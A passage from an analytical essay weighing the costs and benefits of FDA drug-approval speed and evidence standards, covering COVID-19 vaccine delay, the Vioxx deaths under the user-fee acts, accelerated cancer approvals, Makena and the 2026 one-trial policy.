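The first two columns cover only the years after the patent expires. The last column averages the effects over the drug's whole life, at an interest rate of 6%, and includes the loss of new inventions. It suggests that a single generic does slightly more harm than good, while the second and third are clearly worth having. Applying the model to the American market, Mulligan estimates that the increase in generics from 2012 to 2020 was worth about 1% of the revenue that drugs earn under patent. By comparison, he puts Peltzman's estimate for the 1962 law at about 8% of industry revenue.

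The loss of inventions is an assumption. Mulligan supposes that patents already last the right length of time, and calculates that for this to be true, 1% more profit must bring less than 0.1% more new drugs. If companies respond more strongly to profits, faster generic approval would be less valuable and might do harm. The model also predicts that the first generic halves the markup, which Mulligan concedes is more than usually happens.

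Generic drugs are good evidence that a slow approval process can cost patients money while protecting them from very little. But they are not evidence about how large the trials for a new compound should be, because the expensive trials are already done when a generic company applies.

### The cost of waiting for COVID-19 vaccines

It was uncertain whether the COVID-19 vaccines would work, but the harm from waiting is easier to estimate for them than for most drugs, because we know which disease they prevent and how many people were dying of it.

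Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its vaccine on January 13, 2020, made a batch for trials by February 7 and gave a volunteer the first dose on March 16. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Mulligan calculates the cost of a six-month delay in two ways. The simpler one counts only deaths:

½ year × 500,000 deaths a year × 90% effectiveness × $2.1 million = $0.47 trillion.

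The $2.1 million is the value he places on preventing one death. He starts from $9.8 million for an average American and reduces it because people who died of COVID-19 were mostly old or ill. They would otherwise have had about 4.1 more years of healthy life, compared with 19.1 for the general population, with later years given less weight. Measured this way, a six-month delay means the loss of about 920,000 healthy life-years, or 35,000 per week.

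His second method adds the value of returning to normal life. He estimates that closing all nonessential activity costs $4.3 trillion over six months and reduces output by 25.4%. If a vaccine raised private output by 3%, the six-month gain would be about $0.5 trillion; at 10%, it would be $1.7 trillion. He then adds the value of reducing deaths by a third to two-thirds, rather than 90%, because people would take more risks once a vaccine arrived. The total is between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, or $26 billion to $79 billion a week.

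The six-month figure is illustrative, and Mulligan does not estimate how much delay the FDA actually caused. Part of the wait in 2020 was for trials that most people would have wanted anyway. He also assumes that a delay in approval delays manufacturing and distribution by the same amount.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation uses vaccines that turned out to work, and nobody knew in the spring of 2020 that they would. If a vaccine had only an even chance of working, the expected cost of waiting for the results would be half as large, and the trials would have protected people from relying on a useless vaccine. Even half of $18 billion a week is a high price for a delay that doesn't produce better evidence. The calculation is therefore a strong argument for shortening reviews and manufacturing vaccines before approval, but a weaker one for skipping trials.

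Mulligan also points out that people take other measures while a product is unavailable. In the pandemic, 20% of adults skipped or delayed medical care for serious problems to avoid infection, and officials closed schools without having to show that this was safe or effective. A strict approval rule may lead people to rely on measures with even less evidence behind them. But the school example is weaker than he suggests, because no approval rule could have supplied a vaccine in time to prevent the closures. The first day of closed schools in most states was March 16, the same day as Moderna's first injection. Faster approval could still have helped some schools reopen sooner, since many districts made teachers' vaccination a condition of reopening.

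### Lag between countries since the 1990s

The American lag that Wardell described did not last. Danzon and Keuffel report that the United States has not trailed the major European markets since the 1990s, and may have led them in the number and timing of important new drugs. The user-fee acts had sped up American reviews. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan had also aligned their requirements enough for a company to submit much the same evidence to each.

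The remaining differences in launch dates between the United States and Europe seem to come more from prices than from approval. Many countries base the price they pay for a drug on what other countries pay, so a company may delay selling a drug in a country with low prices because doing so could lower the price elsewhere. Launch dates are therefore no longer a good way to compare how strict regulators are.

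Japan was the main exception in the period they reviewed, which ended around 2010. Its prices for new drugs were relatively high, yet drugs arrived unusually late because the government required some trials on Japanese patients. The FDA was also unwilling to rely on foreign trials when Grabowski and colleagues wrote in 1978. Making companies repeat trials at home can cause a long lag even if a country requires no stronger evidence than others do.

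One country's decision can also cause drug loss in another. In 1999 Wyeth withdrew its vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea, from the American market. The vaccine carried a small risk of serious bowel obstruction, and few American children died of rotavirus. The risk might have been well worth taking in poor countries, where many more children died of the disease, but the vaccine became unavailable there too. Danzon and Keuffel note that those countries had shown no interest in it, so the American decision was probably not the only cause.

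### Separating the evidence threshold from the rest of the law

The estimates for the 1960s do not separate the efficacy requirement from the law's other changes, such as the controls on human trials and the end of automatic approval. Peltzman's figure also combines the loss from fewer drugs with the loss from less advertising. In one version of their equation, Grabowski and colleagues replaced D with the FDA's average approval time, which implied that regulation had multiplied costs by 1.86. But approval times probably rose along with the other requirements, so this result does not show that faster reviews alone would have prevented the loss of new drugs.

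Costs also kept rising long after 1962 without any comparable change in the law. Danzon and Keuffel report that companies' direct spending per new drug grew by more than 7% a year after inflation in the 1980s. The average application included about 1,600 patients in the late 1970s and 5,300 in the late 1990s. The FDA may have been quietly asking for more evidence, but companies were also taking on harder diseases and long-term conditions that need longer trials.

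Average delays can also exaggerate how long patients waited for the best drugs. The economists David Dranove and David Meltzer estimated that the time from a drug's first patent application to its approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to almost 6 in the 1960s and 14 by the mid-1980s. More important drugs took less time, and this difference had already begun in the 1950s. They credited the companies as much as the FDA for it.

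The studies therefore give a reasonable idea of how the 1962 law as a whole affected the number of new drugs in its first decade. They do not show how many more drugs would have appeared if the FDA had kept every other requirement but accepted a 5% chance of passing a useless drug instead of 2.5%. A government choosing the margin for a decision market needs an estimate of what changing the margin alone would do.

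## Whether rare large harms outweigh faster approval

The user-fee acts are a good test of the effect of speed alone, because their fees and deadlines shortened the FDA's reviews without changing the evidence threshold. At first, economists who added up the results found that the public gained several times as much as it lost. That finding depends largely on how many people one painkiller, Vioxx, killed.

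### What the acts changed

The fee a company paid to submit an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 by 2004. Fees eventually covered about half the cost of reviewing drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to complete 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs (those that meet an unmet need) and within 12 months (later ten) for the rest. It could meet a deadline by replying with a list of deficiencies instead of approving the drug. But if it missed its targets, it risked losing the fees that paid its reviewers.

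The average approval took 28.2 months in 1987–1992, 18.6 under the first act and 16.1 under the second. Approvals were already getting faster before the acts, so not all of the improvement was due to them. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) separated the acts' effect from the earlier trend using data on 662 drugs. After adjusting for factors such as disease type and priority status, it found that approval times fell by about 1.7% a year before the acts, 9–10% a year under the first act and 5% a year under the second. It then estimated how long each drug's approval would have taken if the earlier trend had continued.

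### How the gain was estimated

The researchers had US sales figures for 284 of the drugs from 1998 to 2002. They used a typical sales curve to extend each drug's sales over 15 years, and discounted later sales by 3% a year. Total sales were worth $1,149 billion with the actual approval dates and $1,134 billion with the later ones. After subtracting production costs and user fees, companies gained about $11 billion from the earlier approvals.

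A 1.3% gain in sales equals about five months' interest at 3% a year, so the acts in effect brought the average dollar of sales forward by about five months.

The researchers then added patients' consumer surplus, the measure Peltzman used. In the study's most favorable case, demand follows a straight line, so patients gain half as much as the company does while the patent lasts, and more once generics arrive. This adds $19 billion and brings the total to $31 billion after rounding. In the least favorable case, the company captures the drug's full value until the patent expires, and the total is $18 billion. Dividing these totals by $100,000 per life-year gives a gain equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

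These life-year figures are a dollar gain divided by an assumed value per life-year, not estimates of how much longer people lived. A popular hay fever drug would raise them even if it extended no one's life, because people pay for it. Valuing a life-year at $300,000 instead would reduce the figures to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years.

The method may also undervalue speed for drugs that save lives, because patients who die during a delay cannot use the drug later. It assumes that a delay moves all of a drug's sales to a later date, so the only loss is interest.

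### How the harm was bounded

The FDA and companies withdrew about 2–3% of drugs both before and after the acts, with no significant difference in timing. But withdrawals are so rare that this comparison could easily miss a real change, so Philipson and his coauthors tried to calculate the most harm the acts could have done. They took the nine drugs that companies had submitted under the first two acts and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of them without the acts, and that none had helped anyone.

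Their data on deaths came from the FDA's database of suspected side effects, which relies on reports from doctors, patients and companies. They assumed that each person who died would otherwise have had a normal life expectancy.

| Drug | Reported deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx (arthritis pain) | 1,349 | 21,815 |
| Cerivastatin (cholesterol) | 883 | 14,086 |
| Troglitazone (diabetes) | 688 | 13,048 |
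| Six other drugs | 332 | 6,652 |
| Total | 3,252 | 55,601 |

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, widened the estimated gain to between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years and kept the estimated loss at about 56,000. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, concluded that before 1992 the FDA had probably provided too much safety at the expense of speed. They acknowledged that the calculation left out nonfatal injuries, and the database contained about 16,000 hospitalizations for such injuries.

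At $300,000 per life-year, the lower estimate of the gain barely exceeds the loss, so the result was already less secure than the headline comparison suggests.

### Recounting the Vioxx deaths

The bigger problem is that actual deaths can exceed reported deaths. Like the accident reports that Gieringer used, the FDA's database tends to miss ordinary heart attacks that a drug has caused. For some kinds of drugs, as many as 94% of adverse reactions go unreported.

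A recalculation published in 2024 replaced the reported Vioxx deaths with a statistical estimate and left the rest of the method alone. It starts from 88,000 to 140,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and assumes that 44% of them were fatal:

- 88,000 × 44% = 38,720 deaths
- 140,000 × 44% = 61,600 deaths

If each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, the average in the original study, Vioxx alone caused the loss of between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years. This is at least twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from the acts.

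In dollar terms, the recalculation turns a gain of $14 billion to $31 billion into a loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. Both losses are measured from the highest gain, $31 billion. The $1 billion loss comes from subtracting $32 billion of harm, calculated with a life-year valued at $100,000 and future harm discounted at 9% a year. The $201 billion loss comes from subtracting $232 billion, calculated with a life-year valued at $300,000 and a discount rate of 3%.

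The $1 billion figure is inconsistent because it discounts the harm at 9% and the gain at 3%. If both are discounted at 3% and a life-year is valued at $100,000, the harm is roughly $48 billion to $76 billion, and the acts caused a net loss of $17 billion to $62 billion.

### How reliable the death estimate is

The higher estimate, of 88,000 or more cases, comes from David Graham, an FDA scientist who testified to the Senate in November 2004, two months after Merck withdrew Vioxx. He had helped to study the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan, who took painkillers of this general type. But he told the senators that he based the higher estimate on two of Merck's own trials, not on those records (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

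In the first trial, VIGOR, patients on a high dose of Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The second, APPROVe, compared a standard dose with a placebo, and the estimate takes the risk as doubled. About 17.6% of American prescriptions were for high doses. Other studies suggested that between 7.9 and 12.4 of every 1,000 similar patients would have a heart attack in a year without Vioxx. The published range implies that Americans took the drug for a combined total of about 7.3 million years, so the lower figure is

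7.3 million × 0.0079 × (0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1) ≈ 88,000.

The 4 and the 1 are the extra risks at the two doses, measured in multiples of the normal rate. Both estimates are uncertain. APPROVe had only 2,586 patients, of whom 45 on Vioxx and 25 on placebo had heart attacks or other cardiovascular events. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen instead of a placebo, so Vioxx might have looked worse because naproxen protected the heart, though the Kaiser records showed no such protection.

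The effect was smaller in the Kaiser records. Vioxx users had 34% more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, though the data were also compatible with no increase. Graham used those records to estimate nearly 28,000 additional cases nationally, a figure he called extremely conservative. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) gives the estimate as 27,785 for 1999 to 2003.

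The share who died is also uncertain. The 44% figure is a national average, Graham gave the senators an estimate of 30–40%, and 27% of the cases in the Kaiser study were fatal. The table combines these estimates.

| Additional cases | Share fatal | Deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,785 | 27% | 7,500 | 120,000 |
| 27,785 | 44% | 12,200 | 200,000 |
| 88,000 | 27% | 23,800 | 390,000 |
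| 88,000 | 44% | 38,700 | 630,000 |
| 140,000 | 44% | 61,600 | 1,000,000 |

Patients lost about 34,000 life-years to the other eight drugs, by the original count. Vioxx would therefore have had to kill between 9,000 and 17,000 people to cancel the gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The figure in the first row is below that range, the second is within it, and the other three are above it. At $300,000 per life-year, the figure in every row is enough to reverse the result.

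Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these deaths were the output of a mathematical model with many assumptions, not real deaths. That is true, but the estimated benefits of faster approval also come from a model. Even the lowest estimate in the table is more than five times the number of reported deaths, so the original figure was not the "extreme upper bound" that its authors called it. If the acts were responsible for all the deaths from Vioxx, they probably did more harm than good.

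### Whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx

The acts may not have caused all of those deaths. Merck applied in November 1998 and the FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. If the acts brought it to market only five months early, they added about a twelfth to its time on sale. That share of the harm is roughly 50,000 to 80,000 life-years even on the higher death estimates, well below the gain from faster approval.

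The acts caused the rest of the harm only if a slower FDA would have refused the drug. If we use the recalculation's numbers for Vioxx and ignore the other eight drugs, the chance of refusal would have to be at least 18% to 49% for the expected harm to cancel the gain.

A slower review might have mattered. If the trend before 1992 had continued, an average application from late 1998 would have taken about two years. Merck's VIGOR results appeared in 2000, so FDA reviewers might have seen the fivefold difference in heart attacks before they decided. But the agency analyzed those results in early 2001, and Vioxx stayed on the market until Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Removing a drug is harder than refusing one, as the review of pre-1962 drugs showed. Still, because the FDA left Vioxx on sale for more than three years after analyzing the results, it might well have approved the drug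 with a warning if it had seen them earlier.

Requiring stronger evidence of efficacy would not have helped, because Vioxx did relieve pain, just as the drugs in CAST did suppress extra heartbeats.

Longer and larger trials could have revealed the danger. Suppose one patient in 100 normally has a heart attack each year and a drug doubles that rate. At the usual levels of statistical significance and power, a year-long trial would need about 2,300 patients per group, and a three-month trial would need about 9,400. If the true increase were 34%, as in the Kaiser records, even a year-long trial would need nearly 16,000 per group. The average application in the late 1990s covered 5,300 patients in total. Requiring the largest of these trials for every painkiller before sale would be very expensive and would delay the safe ones too.

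Acting sooner on evidence that emerges after approval looks more promising. If Americans took Vioxx at a steady rate, about 70% of its use came after 2000. Withdrawing it soon after the VIGOR trial could have prevented most of the harm without delaying any other drug. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval. But AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time to the first safety action, though some actions came earlier.

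### Fast reviews and approvals close to the deadline

Vioxx is one case, so several researchers have looked for a wider connection between speed and harm. In *The risk we bear* (2008), Mary Olson studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. After adjusting for how many people took each drug and how ill they were, she found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects. Once Olson accounted for review speed, it made little difference whether a drug had come in under the user-fee system.

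Part of the difficulty is that the FDA hurries drugs that are unusual in other ways. Novel drugs often get priority reviews and also tend to have more side effects. A drug that reaches America first has no foreign safety record. Grabowski and Wang (2008) therefore examined review time, novelty and launch lag together in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* Olson also adjusted for novelty and foreign launches, but such adjustments may not capture everything that led the FDA to hurry a particular drug.

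Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked at the deadlines instead. The FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug that was still pending in the sixth month of review as one still pending in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did. This pattern is hard to explain except by the deadlines.

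The evidence about safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32.

After the FDA pointed out mistakes in an earlier version of this research, Carpenter corrected the figures and said the agency's own records also contained errors. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, severe safety problems affected 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few would change the comparison considerably. Vioxx was one of the near-deadline approvals,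 according to CTV News.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 study with corrected data and more adjustments, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer. Still, the link could plausibly arise without deadlines causing harm, because difficult applications take all the available time and difficult drugs are more likely to cause trouble later.

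Carpenter and his coauthors suspect that reviewers facing deadlines skimp on the last steps of a review. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end, and drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee. If skimping is the cause, the FDA could keep most of the gain in speed by letting reviewers miss a deadline without risking the agency's funding. Carpenter and his coauthors say the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

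### Why a good average is weak evidence

Harm from new drugs is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Three of the nine withdrawn drugs caused 88% of the loss in the original count. In the recalculation, Vioxx alone accounts for about 95% or more of the loss. The number of withdrawals doesn't show this, because a drug linked to 13 reported deaths counts as much as Vioxx.

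The acts' estimated gain averages about 630 to 1,090 life-years for each of the 284 drugs. On the recalculation's figures, one disaster like Vioxx cancels the gain from 570 to 1,570 drugs. At the 1990s rate of about 27 new drugs a year, faster approval would break even if it caused one additional disaster of that size every 21 to 57 years.

A few years without a disaster cannot show that faster approval causes fewer than one per 570 drugs. If it caused one every 30 years on average, there would still be a 72% chance that any given decade would pass without one. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 570, the FDA would have to approve about 1,700 drugs in a row without a disaster, which would take more than 60 years. A government that loosened its rule for adopting policies would have the same problem, since thirty harmless policies would reveal little about the chance of a ruinous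 one.

Faster approval can also have rare, very large benefits. Mulligan's figures for the COVID-19 vaccines imply that each week of delay led to the loss of about 35,000 healthy life-years. At that rate, the estimated harm from Vioxx equals the loss from delaying a single vaccination program by roughly 18 to 29 weeks. The study of the user-fee acts covered drugs submitted before October 2002, so it includes no benefit of comparable size. A longer record might have contained another drug as harmful as Vioxx or one far more valuable than any in the sample, and either could have changed the answer.

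Regulators can limit the worst harms without slowing every approval. Vioxx, which treated a condition that seldom kills, killed so many people because millions took it while its effect on the heart was still uncertain. The FDA could require larger safety trials for drugs it expects very many people to take, or limit sales until a long trial is complete. A drug for a rare and fatal disease could injure far fewer people, so the risk of another Vioxx is a poor reason to delay its approval.

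## What happened when the evidence bar was lowered

The user-fee acts made the FDA faster without reducing the evidence it required. In 1992, the year of the first act, the agency also began to approve some drugs on weaker evidence. This has brought useful drugs to patients sooner, as critics of strict approval expect, but it has also let in drugs that were never shown to work, as defenders expect. A few drugs account for most of the benefit.

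### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate measure, an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the company or the FDA is supposed to withdraw the drug for that use. The agency created the program for HIV drugs, but 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs, according to Fortune (2024).

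The early evidence is often thin. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The typical trial behind the original approval had 143 patients, and more than two-thirds of the trials had no control group.

Several researchers have counted how many of these drugs helped patients. One group followed 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 43% improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. Yet the FDA converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% were withdrawn, and 15% were still awaiting a decision.

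Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, looked only at survival. Of 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, 27 were known by late 2024 to have lengthened patients' lives, 30 were known not to have, and the effect of the other 33 was still unknown. That is a 47% success rate among the 57 with known results, but the rate may well be lower among the other 33, because the benefits of weaker drugs tend to take longer to confirm.

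Longer survival is also hard to show, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which can hide a real benefit. Only a third of the confirmatory trials for the 102 converted approvals showed longer survival. But when Tibau and colleagues applied a European scale that also considers side effects, quality of life and delayed progression, 47% of the trials they could score earned a high rating and 23% a low one.

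### Life-years gained

The share of drugs that succeed doesn't show how much good accelerated approval does, so Naci and colleagues estimated the life-years gained by patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for people 65 and older. They counted patients who started a drug between its accelerated approval and either its withdrawal or its conversion to regular approval, through the end of 2020. They assumed these patients would otherwise have received the control treatment.

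Most trials report median survival, so the researchers assumed a constant risk of death to get a full survival curve. For example, if a drug raises median survival from 10 months to 15, average survival rises from 14.4 months to 21.6. Each patient gains 7.2 months on average, minus any time after the model's cut-off at the end of 2022.

About 179,000 patients gained 76,000 life-years, an average of about five months each. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the total: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Nearly half of the approvals produced no gain, and four seemed to shorten lives. The benefits of a lower bar are therefore heavy-tailed, like the harms of faster review. A program can do a lot of good even if most of its drugs fail, but it would lose most of that good if it missed the two or three best drugs.

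The total may be too low, because the researchers assumed no gain where survival data were missing. A constant risk of death also fits badly when a minority of patients live for many years, as some do on drugs like nivolumab. On the other hand, companies might have finished their confirmatory trials sooner if they had been unable to sell the drugs in the meantime. In that case, less of the early access was due to the program.

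Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion on these drugs, or about $263,000 per life-year. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. The cost per life-year was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. When the researchers limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost across all the drugs fell to $179,000 per life-year. Part of the spending is company profit, which the economists who studied the user-fee acts counted as a gain. These figures therefore overstate the cost to society, though not the cost to taxpayers.

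### How long confirmation takes

In the study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time from accelerated approval was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Drugs that lengthened survival took 2.2 years to gain regular approval, and the others that gained it took 3.7. Patients therefore get a shorter period of early access to the best drugs than to the weakest. Naci and colleagues found the same pattern in breast cancer, where drugs that lengthened survival reached a final decision after 16 months on average and the others after 36.

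Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one took 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial had started before the accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it had not. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require companies to start the trial before accelerated approval. This probably won't save the full 2.8-year difference in every case, since companies may start trials early for the drugs they are most confident in.

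Some companies also miss their deadlines. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States were overdue. In the same study, 23 withdrawn uses that the FDA had approved based on trials without a control group had stayed on the market for five years on average, and one had stayed for ten.

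### Makena

A drug can stay on sale for years after its confirmatory trial fails. Makena was an injected hormone for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on one trial of 463 women. In that trial, about 37% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Length of pregnancy was a surrogate measure, and the company still had to show that the babies were healthier.

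The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had about 1,700 participants and reported its results in 2019. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and about 5% of the babies in each group died or had serious complications. That October, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the trial failed and 12 years after Makena went on sale.

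The manufacturer argued that most of the women in PROLONG lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first trial. The argument was reasonable, but FDA staff looked for a higher-risk group in which the drug worked and found none.

If the FDA had seen both trials in 2011, it would probably have refused to approve Makena. But the drug was already on sale when the second trial came out, so the same evidence led to four years of argument instead. As with the pre-1962 drugs, approval had become the status quo. For four uses of cancer drugs that failed their confirmatory trials, withdrawal came between 1 and 47 months after the results were reported, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

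A default protects whatever is in place, whether or not it works. A decision market with a margin would also protect a policy the government adopted by mistake, because repealing it would be a new proposal that had to clear the margin too.

### Weak evidence without a confirmatory trial

Accelerated approval at least requires the company to run a confirmatory trial, which regular approval does not. Researchers writing in *JAMA* in 2026 worry that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little. They found that over the past two decades most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses, and that these relied on surrogate measures, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

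The same gap appears when the FDA converts an accelerated approval to a regular one because of a second surrogate result. A researcher told RAPS that the agency cannot then ask for more clinical trials, and that companies have little incentive to run one that might turn out badly. Defenders of strict approval want the ban on unapproved sales to solve this problem. About half of the conversions that Naci and colleagues studied had no evidence of longer survival. Accelerated approval has this poor record even though it is the program that checks its drugs most closely, and researchers know less about drugs approved in other ways.

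The number of studies supporting each new drug approval also fell steadily from 2016 to 2024. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, built a database of the new drugs that the FDA approved in those years and the 6,763 studies linked to them. From 2017 on, the most common number of studies per approval was one. Companies sponsored a growing share of the studies, while the government's National Institutes of Health supported fewer. On average, sponsors took longer than the legal limit of one year to post their results.

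The most common number of supporting studies is not the average, and many drugs still had more than one. A shift toward cancer and rare diseases, where the FDA has long accepted single trials, could also explain part of the decline. Kaplan thinks the trend raises concerns about safety and effectiveness, but a count of studies cannot show whether the FDA approved more ineffective drugs.

### One pivotal trial as the default

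Prasad and Makary turned this practice into official policy in February 2026. A company would normally need one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as an explanation of how the drug works, animal results, data on similar drugs or records from ordinary medical care.

Requiring a second trial cuts an ineffective drug's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, but effective drugs must also pass twice. If each trial has 90% power, an effective drug's chance of passing both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the second trial raises the share of effective drugs that fail from 10% to 19%.

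Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the candidate drugs work. The table shows how a second trial changes the results for 1,000 drugs at these settings.

| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 | Useless drugs kept out by a second trial | Working drugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.2 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| 500 | 12.2 | 45.0 |

Prasad and Makary argue that the two-trial rule makes sense if companies are testing inert substances, but that companies now usually know how a drug acts and have measured its effects on the body before a pivotal trial. If they are right, the bottom row is the most realistic, and requiring a second trial keeps out about four good drugs for every useless one. For a disease like ALS, where most drugs have failed, the top row may be more realistic.

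Second trials are also expensive. In the middle row, 200 drugs pass their first trial. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a second trial at $30 million to $150 million, so running one for all 200 drugs would cost $6 billion to $30 billion, or roughly $300 million to $1.5 billion for each useless drug kept off the market.

The FDA could avoid much of the loss of good drugs by asking for one larger trial. Suppose a company put the patients from both trials into a single trial and had to meet a threshold of 6 in 10,000. A useless drug would be no more likely to pass than under the two-trial rule, but a good drug would pass about 91% of the time instead of 81%. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

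Makena shows the limits of relying on a single large trial. If the drug were useless, a difference between the groups as large as the one in its first trial would occur less than once in 5,000 trials, so Makena would have met even the 6-in-10,000 threshold. But the placebo group had an unusually high rate of premature birth, which may have made the drug look effective. The threshold guards only against chance differences between the groups. A second trial, with different patients and doctors, also guards against unusual participants and mistakes the investigators made in the first one.

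Prasad and Makary do allow for such cases. They say the FDA may ask for another trial if the first has a weakness, if nobody understands how the drug works, or if the trial used a surrogate or short-term outcome. Makena might have needed a second trial under their policy. They also point out that two badly designed trials are no better than one.

### What a new default changes

Two-thirds of the new drugs that the FDA's drug center approved in 2024 already relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Kristen Hege, a former executive at Bristol Myers Squibb, called the one-trial policy "more of a talking point" and said she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. But she worked on cancer drugs, and the policy could matter more in psychiatry, immunology and metabolic disease.

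Prasad and Makary reply that defaults influence how people and institutions think, so a formal change will encourage companies to develop more drugs. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, also thinks the change shifts power toward companies. Previously a company had to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough, and now the FDA has to explain why it wants a second. But he doubts the number of one-trial approvals will rise much, because the agency will probably still want two trials for common diseases.

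If defaults are as powerful as Prasad and Makary believe, the new default could also discourage reviewers from asking for a second trial when one is needed. Prasad and Makary cite psychological research on the power of defaults in general, but no evidence about drug approval. The withdrawal of Makena is at least consistent with their claim, since a default seems to have made experts slow to act on a clear result.

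Other critics objected to how the FDA made the change. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whom the two officials had consulted and said a two-page opinion article could not replace a detailed explanation. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer work for many years, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the policy and how officials announced it were among his reasons for leaving the agency. Califf found the scientific reasoning acceptable but wanted more detail, including on the promised data collection after approval.

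Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, thinks companies need predictable rules more than lower standards. The FDA had recently gone back on agreements with several companies about what evidence they needed. A company that runs one trial and then learns it needs two could lose years. Singh therefore advised companies to continue with two trials if they had already agreed on them with the FDA and could afford them. If many companies do the same, the new one-trial default will save less time and money than Prasad and Makary expect.

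### The FDA in late 2026

Singh's caution looks reasonable given what has happened since. Makary left in May, and the government withdrew its choice of a permanent successor on November 18 (Gardner 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). At the end of November, the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner in place of Kyle Diamantas. Some analysts now expect no permanent commissioner before the president's term ends (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The June draft guidance still favors one trial, but it does not bind the agency.

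Another of Makary's policies has stalled. The FDA began the priority voucher program in June 2025 to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that served national priorities. It awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. It has awarded none since May, and Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

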